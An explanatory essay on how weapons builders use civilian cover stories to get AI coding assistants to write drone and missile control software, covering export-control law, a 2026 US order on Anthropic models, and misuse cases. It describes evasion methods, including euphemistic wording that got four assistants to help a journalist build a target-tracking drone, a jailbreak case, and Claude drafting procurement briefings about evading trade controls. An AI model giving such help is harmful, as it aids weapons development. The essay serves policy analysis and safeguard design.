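# Weapons design under civilian cover stories: the misuse of AI coding assistants

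## Why the same control software serves civilian machines and weapons

Coding assistants are AI models that write, test and edit software on request. Engineers use them for the software that steers a drone, follows an object through a camera or drops a load at the right moment. Such software works in much the same way in a civilian machine and in a weapon. Someone building a weapon can therefore describe the work to a coding assistant as civilian and receive code that would suit either purpose. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes four operations in which people used Claude to develop weapons software.

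Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research centre in Massachusetts, asked a team of AI agents to plan a drone flight from Biggs Airfield in Texas to the Rio Grande, along the river for seven miles, and back. The route had to avoid no-fly zones and stay within altitude limits. The agents found the most direct route that did so and drew it on a map. The project, ASCEND, began as a planner for search and rescue. Its sponsors now include the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US civil aviation, and the Office of the Under Secretary of War. Two Army units, the 101st Airborne and the 75th Ranger Regiment, have shown interest in it.

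If a stranger sent the same request to a coding assistant, they might be on a rescue team looking for people stranded on the riverbank, or they might be a smuggler or a scout looking for something to attack. The airfield, the river and the height limits define the task, but they don't show what the drone carries or what happens when it arrives. A request to avoid no-fly zones doesn't reveal the purpose either. The laboratory lists the locations of adversaries alongside weather and no-fly zones as things a flight planner looks up, and the program that draws the path handles them all as constraints.

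### What the software does

Engineers divide the steering of a vehicle into guidance, navigation and control (GNC). Isser (2022) defines each in *Introduction to Guidance, Navigation, and Control (GNC)*, written for a US defence information centre. Navigation establishes where the vehicle is, how fast it is moving and which way it points. Guidance works out the path from there to the destination and the changes in speed and direction needed to follow it. Control moves the rudders, fins or motors so that the vehicle follows the path and stays stable in wind or waves. Isser places missiles, spacecraft, aircraft, ground vehicles and ships under this one discipline, so the "designated target" in the definition of guidance can be a docking port or an enemy ship.

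Another function, object tracking, locates one object in a camera image and follows it from frame to frame as it moves or turns. Timed release, also relevant here, calculates when to drop a load so that it lands where the operator wants it.

Civilian and military engineers have borrowed control technology from each other. In the case of the moon lander and the missile, the weapon came first. MIT Technology Review's *Apollo's Rocket Scientists* (2009) recounts that MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory won contracts in the mid-1950s for the navigation systems of several ballistic missiles. These included Polaris, which had to be guided from a submarine to a fixed target without any outside signal that an enemy could jam. The same laboratory later developed the guidance system for the Apollo spacecraft, and according to the Computer History Museum, Polaris's onboard computer inspired Apollo's.

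Tracking software provides a newer pair of examples. DroneXL's *DJI Active Track 360 Full Tutorial* (2024) explains how to film a cyclist with a DJI camera drone: the user drags a box around the cyclist on the screen, and the drone locks on. In one mode, according to DJI, the drone then moves in behind the subject and keeps a constant distance. *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026) describes an attack drone, the Shrike. Ukraine began receiving 50,000 Shrikes equipped with Skynode S in July 2026. The operator marks a target through the onboard camera, and the drone locks on and flies into it. The two accounts are nearly interchangeable up to that last step.

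The Shrike's tracking runs on Skynode S, a small computer with flight software from the Swiss-US company Auterion. Auterion calls the product dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications (export law defines the term through lists and end-use rules). In an interview with DroneLife (2024), co-founder Lorenz Meier compared the company's technology to Windows or Android. The battlefield version combines the computer and software Auterion already sells commercially with an application for tracking and the final approach. Meier also created PX4, an open-source autopilot. Dronecode, the foundation project behind PX4, says it provides guidance, navigation and control for aircraft across the drone industry.

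When the task is dropping a load, combatants can reuse the whole civilian drone, not just its software. Scientific American reports that a decade ago the company Zipline used drones to drop blood products by parachute to remote clinics in Ghana and Rwanda. Combatants have since converted consumer quadcopters to drop grenades, and one test in Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) is modelled on this use. Khomenko reports in *Russia Forms Units of “Agricultural Drones” to Mirror Ukrainian Tactics* that Russia's defence ministry has formed units around heavy drones designed for farming.

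The people who write such software have tried to keep it out of weapons. The developers of ArduPilot, a free autopilot popular with hobbyists, adopted a code of conduct in which ArduPilot (2018) commits them to try to understand the intent behind work that might serve a weapon, and not knowingly to support weaponization. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service used ArduPilot in an attack on Russian bomber bases. "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago. Crazy," wrote its co-founder Chris Anderson, whom 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* quotes. Weaver (2025), in *Walking Into Spiderwebs*, infers from the footage that the autopilot carried the drones to preset waypoints and that people then steered them by hand onto the aircraft. If so, the software did for the attackers what it does for any hobbyist. (Ukraine claimed 41 aircraft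 hit; independent counts in the first days came to about a dozen.)

A pledge binds only the people who make it, not those who download the code. ArduPilot now also has rules for AI assistants that contribute to the project, including a ban on generating code that supports weaponization. It is unclear how an assistant would recognise such code.

### What separates a weapon from a civilian machine

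Civilian machines and weapons differ in their payload, target, required performance, testing conditions and end user. A coding assistant has much more information about some of these than others.

The most obvious difference between a civilian machine and a weapon is the payload, which leaves little trace in software. A release program needs to account for a load's weight and how it falls, and a box of vaccine and an explosive can be similar in both respects. The assistant can't see the payload, though the user may name it in a request or a label in a project file may identify it.

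Targets leave more evidence, mostly in project files, because a tracking program needs categories of objects to look for and a mission plan needs locations. Anthropic's threat report describes a group of Russia-based freelancers who were building a swarm of attack drones. They trained a vision model to sort objects into "enemy" and "friendly", and they repeatedly used a fixed point in Ukraine's Donetsk region for demonstration strikes. A film crew would not need those categories or a strike location. Other parts of the same project, such as the code that keeps a drone level, would look the same in any aircraft.

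Engineers usually have to state the performance they need, so their requests tend to include it. Sometimes this is enough to identify a weapon, as with a group in northern Yemen, also in the threat report, that was working on a ballistic missile with a stated range of more than 2,000 km. Most requirements are less revealing. The Shrike must keep working where satellite navigation and radio links fail, but Auterion advertises the same computer to civilian operators who fly indoors, where satellite signals are also poor. A requirement for accuracy is even weaker evidence, because parcel services also need it to deliver to the right garden.

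Test conditions can be more revealing. A delivery company has no reason to test against decoys or a vehicle that is trying to escape. But the assistant learns of a test only if the user writes the simulation with it or brings back the results. The Yemeni group returned to Claude within hours of a guided rocket test launch that apparently failed, to find out why.

The code does not show who the end user will be, and what a user says about this can be false. One person whom Anthropic associates with a Chinese defence manufacturer had posed as a supplier to the US defence sector. The provider, meaning the company that runs the assistant, may have evidence that the model lacks. Anthropic linked another user to the Chinese military's Academy of Military Sciences partly through account data. The end user can also change after the work is finished, as happened with ArduPilot, and in that case closer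 scrutiny of the original request would not have helped.

### The kill chain

Steering is only one part of an attack. Military planners call the whole sequence the "kill chain", and Air & Space Forces Magazine dates the six-step version to the late 1990s. The table takes its definitions from the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, and adds a rough judgement of how much of each step is software.

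| Step | What happens | How much is software |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Sensors detect a possible target | Partly: sensors collect, software sifts |
| Fix | Operators confirm what it is and exactly where | Mostly, once the sensor data exist |
| Track | Sensors keep it under continuous watch | Mostly |
| Target | Staff choose the means, check legal limits and obtain approval | Partly: software calculates, people approve |
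| Engage | The operator receives the order and the weapon acts | Partly: software steers, hardware does the damage |
| Assess | Analysts compare the result with the aim | Mostly, once the sensor data exist |

How a target is found depends on the setting. On a battlefield, it takes aircraft and cameras. In intelligence work, the raw material is often posts and photographs, so finding a target is data analysis. Anthropic tests it in that form. A small drone also combines several steps. On the Shrike, a person finds and chooses the target by marking it on a screen, and a single software package then tracks it and flies the attack.

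A match with the chain also does not prove hostile purpose. The U.S. Air Force applies the same six steps to airdrops and other non-lethal operations, and a coast guard crew looking for a swimmer also has to find, fix and track. The chain does help show how much of an attack a coding assistant could contribute to. It could help with a good deal of the middle of the chain, but little with the explosive or the airframe.

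### How people use coding assistants, and how providers limit them

The simplest way to use a coding assistant is by chat. The user types a request in a browser and copies out the code the model returns. The model has only what the user has pasted in. Burke (2025), in *Robot builds a robot's brain*, describes building a civilian drone control station this way, with an AI model writing every line. The conversations kept reaching their maximum length, and copying files by hand became unwieldy, so Burke moved the project into an editor where the model could work on the files directly. The whole job took about two weeks of human time, while earlier versions had taken several generations of students.

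An assistant that works inside a project folder is an agent that can read and change files, run the program and try again after an error. It does more of the engineering for a user who is hiding a weapons project, but it also comes across file names, maps and training data that the user would never have put into a chat. The Russia-based freelancers used Claude this way, and the code went straight into their project files.

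Users can also run several agents at once. The ASCEND planner had a manager, a researcher and a route planner. The group in Yemen similarly had one Claude instance write code, another do research and a third review the code. Each instance may then have access to only part of the project.

Providers can stop work they do not want to support through refusals, classifiers and account bans. In a refusal, the model declines a request based on its training and the contents of the conversation. A classifier is a separate model that labels requests or answers so that the provider can block or review them. Anthropic recently introduced classifiers for weapons development, and acknowledges that they will be imperfect because the underlying engineering is dual use. An account ban removes the user, usually after an investigation. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse alone between March 2025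 and March 2026, which it found through automated safeguards and its investigators' work.

These measures often work in sequence. In May 2026 an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on a dangerous virus. The block led to an investigation, which uncovered a platform that was giving researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days, according to the threat report.

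All of these tools need a rule for deciding whom or what to stop, and the river flight shows why that rule is hard to write. A provider could try to judge the purpose behind each request, but this works only as far as the purpose is apparent. It could restrict certain kinds of help whatever the stated purpose, though rescue teams and film crews would lose that help too. Or it could check who the user is and give a known drone company help that it withholds from a stranger. Which of these, or which combination, would hinder weapons builders most while harming everyone else least?

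## What export control means by dual use

Governments regulated goods with both civilian and military uses long before coding assistants existed, and their export rules combine all three approaches open to a provider. Some products need an export licence whatever the buyer intends to do with them. Others need one only if someone knows or suspects that they will go into a weapon. Licensing offices also normally want to know who the final user is.

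The legal definition of dual use is broad. The main EU law on the subject is *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021). Its official summary, EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, defines dual-use items as those that "can be used for both civil and military purposes", including software and technology. Lorries and spreadsheet programs both fit that description. But exporters of lorries don't ordinarily need a licence, because the requirement covers only items on a published list and unlisted items with certain end uses.

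### How the lists sort software and technology

Groups of governments agree on the control lists, and each member writes them into its own law. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers rockets, drones and what goes into making them. In the UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025), a W or an M under an entry shows which regime it came from.

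Wassenaar members must agree unanimously to add an item to the control list, and Russia is a member. According to Mondaq's *EU updates dual-use export control list*, Russia has consistently vetoed additions since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* explains that the EU's 2025 update to its own list included items that the regimes could not agree on but EU members had endorsed.

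In the United States, the State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover arms. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items and some less sensitive military items.

All these rules apply to information as well as hardware. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) defines "technology" as specific information required to develop, produce or use a product. This can be technical data, such as plans, formulae and algorithms, or technical assistance, such as instruction and consulting. Software is a separate category. A coding assistant could supply any of these. The program it writes is software, and helping the user debug it closely resembles consulting. ITAR defines "technical data" more narrowly, as information, other than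 software, required to design, make, operate or repair arms.

The EAR limit "required" technology to the portion that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled performance. Instructions for bringing a missile's guidance up to the accuracy on the control list would probably qualify, but a textbook chapter on estimating a vehicle's position would not, since a tractor manufacturer needs the same chapter.

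For equipment and software, a good deal depends on which of three phrases an entry uses. The MTCR explains each with an example.

| Phrase | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Specially designed" | Items with unique properties for a predetermined purpose | A missile part with no other function or use |
| "Designed or modified" | Items with properties that fit them for one purpose, though they may serve others | A missile pump that can also handle corrosive fluids |
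| "Usable in" or "capable of" | Anything suitable, whatever its maker had in mind | A military-grade memory circuit that would work in a guidance system |

Almost no control software has only one possible use, so "specially designed" alone would cover almost none of it. Most of the annex's software entries therefore read "specially designed or modified". Software counts as modified if someone intentionally changed it to fit a specified purpose, even if it still suits others. The EAR have their own, longer definition of "specially designed". It first covers items that, as a result of their development, have the properties responsible for the controlled performance. It then excludes several groups, including parts and programs equivalent to those in an uncontrolled product already in production.

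### Working through the missile thresholds

The MTCR's strictest group, Category I, covers complete rockets and drones that can deliver at least 500 kg over at least 300 km, along with their major subsystems. Governments start from a "strong presumption of denial" for exports of these, according to the US government's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) Annex Handbook* (2017). Category II covers the rest of the list, including rockets and drones that can fly 300 km with a smaller load. Most Category II equipment and technology has other uses, according to the handbook, and governments have more freedom to approve its export.

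Suppose a company advertises a rocket that carries 400 kg of instruments over 400 km. Under the annex, governments must take account of the trade-off between range and payload. If the rocket could also carry 500 kg at least 300 km, it belongs in Category I, even though its advertised payload of under 500 kg would put it in Category II.

Range also depends on what the machine could do, however its owner uses it. For a drone, the annex counts a one-way flight with full tanks, no wind and the most fuel-efficient flight profile. A survey drone that can fly 160 km out and return therefore has a range of at least 320 km, which puts it in Category II. The calculation ignores data links and operational restrictions, so a weak radio link doesn't reduce the range used to classify the drone.

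Listing by performance is useful because an exporter and an official can both do this arithmetic from the same drawings without discussing anyone's motives, but it misses weapons below the thresholds. An attack drone as small as the Shrike falls far below both. National arms lists cover the finished drone because it is a weapon, but the missile thresholds don't help identify the tracking software it shares with a camera drone.

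Even on this list, an item's intended purpose sometimes affects its classification. A guidance set that would otherwise fall in Category I can drop to Category II if its makers designed it for manned aircraft or for missiles with a range under 300 km. The exporter then has to supply a statement of end use and accept limits on quantity.

### When an unlisted item needs a licence

No list can anticipate everything that a weapons programme might buy, so most systems add a catch-all clause for unlisted items. The EU's earlier law, *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009), remains in force in Britain in amended form. Under it, exporters need a licence if the government has told them that their goods may be intended for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for missiles that could deliver them. The same applies to goods for a military end use in a country under an arms embargo. The current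 EU regulation keeps both grounds. Exporters who learn of such a use on their own must tell the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence.

Flanders and Wallonia set a lower bar, requiring authorisation where an exporter has only "grounds for suspecting" one of these uses (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts.

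The Commerce Department can also privately inform a company by letter that certain exports now need a licence. It has sent these "is informed" letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

The two EU catch-all grounds do not cover unlisted parts for a conventional weapon if the buyer's country is not under an embargo.

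### Published information and basic research

The missile regime exempts technology "in the public domain", meaning technology available without restrictions on its further dissemination, even if it carries a copyright notice. The regime also exempts basic scientific research, which it defines as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and not primarily directed at a practical aim. It exempts published software too, along with general-purpose, mass-market programs that customers can buy from stock and install without much help.

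The American exemptions are similar, but the one for research is broader. Under the EAR, "fundamental research" includes engineering, provided that researchers in the field ordinarily publish such results and have accepted no restrictions on publishing them. ITAR excludes the general scientific, mathematical and engineering principles that schools and universities commonly teach. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on a 2026 dispute over an AI model, connects the EAR's exception for published material with the free access to information that the First Amendment protects. There is also a practical reason for the exception, since regulators cannot use a licence to recall a file that anyone can download.

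These exemptions depend on whether the information is already public and what kind of research produced it, not on how much it would help someone build a weapon.

### A research rocket, a farm drone and a free autopilot

A sounding rocket carries scientific instruments to high altitude for a few minutes of measurements, while a ballistic missile carries a warhead. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) annex lists both in the same entry, with the same thresholds. The annex distinguishes them only by what counts as payload: munitions and fuzes for a missile, and measuring equipment and parachutes for a sounding rocket. The US Commerce list refers exporters of sounding rockets with a range of 300 km or more to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), so American scientists have to treat these rockets as arms.

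The regime's guidelines allow for national space programmes, as long as these "could not contribute to delivery systems for weapons of mass destruction". A rocket powerful enough to reach space could nearly always contribute to such a system, so export decisions depend on how far a government trusts the buyer.

The crop-spraying drone is a stranger entry, because it is listed regardless of range or payload. It qualifies if it can fly either by itself or under control beyond the operator's sight, and if it has or could take a spraying system with a capacity of more than 20 litres. The annex gives pesticides for crop dusting as an example of what might be sprayed. The fear is presumably that someone would fill the tank with a chemical or biological agent. However, the accompanying software and technology entries cover only the long-range rockets and drones, not the sprayer. A customs officer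 could therefore use the list to stop the aircraft, but a coding assistant checking the sprayer's flight code against the same list would find no entry that covers it.

The missile regime does not control open-source autopilots such as ArduPilot and PX4, because they are public. In the United States, published software generally falls outside the EAR, so the end-use rules for exported items don't apply to it either. But if an engineer adapts this code to coordinate the systems of a missile that can fly 2,000 km, the changes are controlled, because the annex covers software modified for that purpose and the changes are not public. They may be only a small part of the program, but they are the part that an engineer would ask a coding assistant to write.

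### Two mistakes about purpose

In 2001 US officials learned that Iraq was buying high-strength aluminium tubes, and had a shipment intercepted. CIA analysts concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, partly because the specifications seemed too exacting for a more ordinary use. Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes fitted an artillery rocket that Iraq already made. The CIA's view prevailed in the national intelligence estimate of October 2002, and Secretary of State Colin Powell presented it to the UN Security Council in February 2003. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which the US and its allies had sent to look for banned weapons, found that the tubes were most likely for rockets.

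Iraq was not allowed to import tubes of that grade for any purpose, so listing by performance had worked. The analysts went wrong when they tried to infer the tubes' purpose from the specification. Both explanations they were considering were military, and the mistake still helped make the case for a war.

The opposite mistake is to believe a false claim of civilian use. In case GTG-27006, Anthropic describes a self-identified procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to look for German-made magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields. They were to reach a Russian customer through a distributor in China, and the manager claimed the customer would use them for civilian biomedical work.

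Export law can take a medical purpose into account. The Australian Government (2021), for example, exempts equipment specially designed for medical use even if it contains a listed component. But a sensor shipped alone is itself a component and would not qualify, so a claim like the manager's proves little without evidence about the buyer.

Anthropic concluded that the manager was buying for Russian government and defence industry customers, although it could not confirm the end customer for some orders. The same operation was looking for aircrew oxygen systems and several thousand space-grade solar wafers. In emails to suppliers, it described the buyer as working for an unnamed research organisation. But in briefings to the manager's director, also written with Claude, it openly described the route through a third country as a way to evade European trade controls.

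A supplier would have seen only the emails. Claude helped with both the emails and the briefings, even though together they were better evidence than an export official usually gets. Anthropic's explanation is that each request, whether for a price quote, a tender document or a list of suppliers, looked mundane on its own. The company eventually banned the account.

### What carries over to a coding assistant

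An official deciding whether to license those magnetometers would have a product specification, a destination and usually an end-user certificate, in which the buyer names the final user and promises not to pass the goods on. The official can also take weeks, consult other agencies and attach conditions. A coding assistant sees no licence or certificate and has to answer within seconds.

Listing by performance works fairly well for coding assistants when the user gives figures. The group in Yemen stated a range of more than 2,000 km, which is over the missile regime's threshold. A provider could refuse such requests without deciding whether the cover story is true. This rule would also turn away engineers who build satellite launch vehicles, unless the provider had some way to clear them. It would miss most work on small drones, for which there is no threshold.

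The catch-all clauses offer providers a standard of proof, "awareness of a high probability", that lies somewhere between certainty and mere suspicion. A provider that waits for certainty will nearly always act too late, while one that acts on any suspicion will refuse many hobbyists. The rule against wilful avoidance is also a useful model, at least as an analogy. In the Moscow case, the briefings and the emails were in one account, and a provider that looks only at single requests has in effect chosen not to see the connection between them.

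The exemption for published information is much harder to apply to AI assistants. They learn largely from public text, and most of what they explain about control engineering is in textbooks. If a provider exempted everything that rests on public knowledge, it would exempt almost every weapons request. It may be better to draw the line as in the autopilot example, between explaining public code and adapting it to a particular weapon, although the assistant would still have to recognise the weapon.

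Export law applies only when something crosses a border or reaches a foreign national, so a provider also needs rules that cover domestic misuse. Someone who builds a weapon in their own country, using an assistant from that country, may break other laws but exports nothing.

### The June 2026 order

On June 12, 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter that applied export law directly to two new AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic then needed a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

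The dispute was about hacking, not steering weapons. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts both sides. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made a cyber weapon possible, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the flaw narrow and said it had exposed a handful of minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick's letter gave a further reason, which was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models.

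The government eased the controls in stages. On June 26 it allowed Mythos 5 to go to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported, but kept the controls on Fable 5. It lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively and address them.

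The order's legal basis was doubtful. Lutnick had relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, but the order covered foreigners from every country, including allies. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked what evidence he had and whether unrestricted models could do the same things. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued but dropped the case when access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the lawsuit did not settle whether the order was legal.

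### Controlling the model or its answers

Rozenshtein considers three things a provider might be exporting when someone abroad uses its model: the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), access to the running model, and the answers it gives.

Export control law fits model weights best, because they are the technology itself. But people who use a model over the internet never receive its weights, so controlling them would mainly affect the provider's foreign staff. The company might need some of those staff to fix the problems that worried the government.

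Export controls fit remote access much less well. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought it had none. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that a Fable user never sees the model's weights or source code.

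The government's best reply may be to point to distillation, in which someone trains a copycat model on many answers. The essay counters that people can also reconstruct source code from a compiled program, with effort, yet the EAR don't treat showing the compiled version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

The 2018 statute behind the EAR defines technology as information "necessary" to develop, produce or use an item, and Rozenshtein argues that this could include a model's answers. The user plainly receives the answer, so the provider has clearly released something. The argument is a weak defence of the June order, because Lutnick's letter named two models but did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help to make. The EAR's own term, "required", may also be narrower than the statute's "necessary".

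The argument looks stronger for coding assistants than it did for the June order. The BIS opinions exempt remote access only if no source code is transferred, and coding assistants deliver source code. If a user abroad requests and receives changes to guidance software for a listed missile, a controlled file has arguably left the country. Unsettled questions include whether the exporter is the provider or the user who typed the request, and how much of the answer was already public. Legion's lawyers also argued that a model and its answers are informational materials, which Congress has protected from control under a separate sanctions law.

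Both policy options have drawbacks. A control on the whole model works even when the safeguards fail, which is the only good argument for the June order, but it takes the model away from everyone. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban on foreign users shut out cyber defenders in partner countries. The control also achieves little if other models have the same abilities. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical thresholds for models of concern, so that developers would at least know which models qualify. The missile regime uses this method, but nobody has yet found a measure for AI models as simple as kilograms and kilometres.

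Controlling answers would leave most legitimate users unaffected and fits existing law better, but no government office could license answers one at a time. The provider would have to use classifiers to make the decisions a licensing official normally makes, without a certificate and often with only the user's own account of what the code is for.

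## What a civilian cover story is

A user's account of a project can mislead even if every technical detail in it is correct. Suppose an engineer asks for code to hold a small aircraft on course in a crosswind and gives its true weight, speed and wing area. The engineer calls it a survey aircraft, but it will carry a warhead. The code still works, because the aircraft's purpose doesn't change how the wind pushes on it. Weapons builders have a strong reason to be truthful about the engineering, since wrong figures would give them code that fails.

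A cover story is a civilian account of a task that hides its military purpose. An account qualifies only if the user knows, when making the request, that the work will serve a weapon, and misstates or omits that fact so that nothing in the account points to a weapon. "Know" can have the same broad meaning as in the US export rules, which would cover an engineer who strongly suspects that a client builds missiles and takes care not to ask.

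A cover story may hide the purpose, the product or the user. The Moscow procurement manager misstated the purpose by claiming that the magnetometers were for biomedical work. According to Anthropic, the group in northern Yemen hid both its goals and the products its software was for. The person who posed as a supplier to the US defence sector lied about the user by hiding whose navy would get the weapons. This was not strictly a civilian cover story, because a defence supplier can be expected to work on weapons. A provider that refuses all weapons work wouldn't need to check such a claim, but one that makes exceptions for friendly militaries would.

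### Jailbreaks, honest requests and unwitting engineers

Three other situations look similar from the provider's side, and each calls for a different response.

| Situation | Does the user know of a military use? | Is the user's account true? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover story | Yes | No, or it omits the military use | The model applies its rules to false or missing facts |
| Jailbreak | Possibly | It may be | The model fails to apply its rules |
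| Honest dual-use request | No | Yes | Nothing, unless the provider refuses it |
| Unwitting engineer | No | Yes, as far as the engineer knows | Someone else has hidden the purpose |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its rules and answer a request it would normally refuse, even an openly harmful one. In an October 2025 case in the AI Incident Database, reporters used a publicly documented jailbreak prompt to get hazardous answers about pathogens and chemical agents from OpenAI models. Developers can respond by training models to follow their rules despite such prompts. This training does little against a cover story, because a model that followed its rules perfectly would still help someone who appeared to work for a survey company.

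An honest dual-use request may match a cover story word for word, as with the river flight. A rule based only on the text will then refuse both or neither, so the provider needs evidence from outside the message to tell them apart.

A harder case is the engineer who doesn't know what the work is for. Anthropic raises the possibility that some researchers who use its models are in this position, and gives a Soviet precedent. The Biopreparat programme, which was ultimately meant to produce biological weapons, employed thousands of researchers. By Anthropic's account, most assumed they were doing basic or defensive research because nobody had told them the overall goal. Ken Alibek, who became the programme's first deputy director and defected to the United States in 1992, described scientists who learned its offensive purpose only after they were promoted into an inner circle.

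If one of those scientists had told a coding assistant that the work was defensive, the statement would have been false but sincere. Follow-up questions would not have helped, since the scientist would have answered them sincerely too. In such a case, the programme's managers tell the cover story to the engineer, who repeats it to the assistant. Anthropic makes this point about biology, but it seems likely to apply to control software as well, because a programmer can write much of it from a specification without seeing the vehicle.

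Anthropic also argues that openly malicious users are often unsophisticated, because more capable ones know that providers are watching and hide their intent. If so, the requests that a model refuses because of their stated purpose will tend to come from less careful weapons builders. The pattern isn't reliable, though, since the group in Yemen hid its goals but still revealed its missile's range.

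### Three hard cases

Suppose a hobbyist uses an AI coding assistant to build a drone that films mountain bikers, and a year later decides to arm it. The earlier requests were still honest. But if the hobbyist comes back for help with better tracking and still calls it a filming project, that description is now a cover story. Whether a request involves a cover story therefore depends on what the user intends when making it, and a user with a long, truthful history can start to lie. If the hobbyist arms the drone without coming back to the assistant, there is no cover story and the provider has nothing to detect.

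A contractor working for a defence ministry may have signed an agreement not to tell outsiders what a component is for. If the contractor tells the assistant that the component is for a civil aircraft, that is a cover story, even though the weapon is lawful. Saying nothing about the component's purpose is a less clear case, but it also meets the definition, because the contractor knowingly leaves out the military use and the provider can't apply its rules to a use it doesn't know about.

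This contractor and the group in Yemen both used a cover story, though it may seem unfair to put them in the same category. If the term applied only to illegitimate weapons, a provider would have to decide which armies are legitimate before it could say whether a user had misled it. It is simpler to use the term for the account and judge the weapon separately. The contractor also has an honest alternative, since the employer can look for a provider that accepts defence work and agree terms with it.

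A student who asks how a vehicle estimates its position from several imperfect sensors, without saying why, is not using a cover story, because the student has no military purpose to hide. People rarely tell a software tool why they want something, so a missing explanation is very weak evidence of weapons work. If providers treated it as suspicious, users would start giving reasons, and dishonest users could do so as easily as students.

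A provider can still limit what it tells the student, whatever the student's reasons for asking. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*, reports that OpenAI's new restrictions apply even if a question "appears harmless". They depend on the user's age and the subject of the question.

### Matt Smith's drone

Matt Smith, a freelance reporter, tried to find out how far a person with little technical skill could get in building an autonomous attack drone from parts on public sale. He wanted to show in a documentary that almost anyone could now do it. His drone would drop chalk instead of an explosive. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published his account, *AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone*, in August 2026 in collaboration with Mother Jones. Smith used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, and told them that the project was research. They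 hesitated at first because he might be making a lethal weapon, but within hours all four were giving him shopping lists and instructions for assembly, wiring and programming.

The hardware took months. A kit he had ordered never arrived, so he bought dozens of separate parts and learned to solder. Wiring diagrams were wrong or missing, and when he put one wire in the wrong place, the assistants were bad at guessing the mistake. He ended up paying people to help, including a young man who knew circuitry and remote-control vehicles, a freelancer in Africa, and a local expert who interpreted the freelancer's advice.

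Smith made much faster progress on the software. By his account, he took a single day to get the onboard computer to recognise a type of moving target, follow it and signal the release mechanism. When he then described the task too plainly, the model refused on the grounds that the program would automatically pick out a target, chase it and release a payload. The model later helped with software to lock on to an object and pursue it, but excluded flight control and release from the job, a limit Smith did not respect.

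In late July, after several crashes, the drone flew a preset route without a pilot. It climbed hundreds of feet, followed the route and returned to within a few feet of its starting point, but hit the ground so fast that it was destroyed. Smith explains that it followed latitude and longitude correctly but did not account for altitude.

Smith calls his method jailbreaking, his term for any evasion of a model's safeguards. Under the narrower definitions above, the case is mixed. One assistant summed up the project as a drone "designed to identify and track a target on its own" and mentioned the documentary. Because that assistant had the central fact, persuasion or a judgement that a demonstration was acceptable explains its help better than deception does. The research story was also partly true, since Smith was making a film and did load chalk. The software work fits the definition of a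 cover story better, because he usually used euphemisms for what the program would do.

The refusal is the most informative moment in the test. A chatbot had already helped Smith with tracking and release, and the functions had changed little when the model refused, but the description had changed. The model could evidently recognise a weapon when a user described one, and had been relying on Smith's wording to determine whether this was one.

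One example is also enough to show that a refusal can fail to end a project. This matters less if another safeguard takes over. Smith quotes Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document on how the model should behave, which says Claude need not act as "the last line of defense" because Anthropic and the businesses that deploy it can have their own safeguards. Smith reports no warning or account ban from any of the four providers, but he doesn't name the model that refused, so readers can't tell which provider's other safeguards should have applied. A reviewer who did look at his account might also have seen that he was a journalist with a bag of chalk and taken no action.

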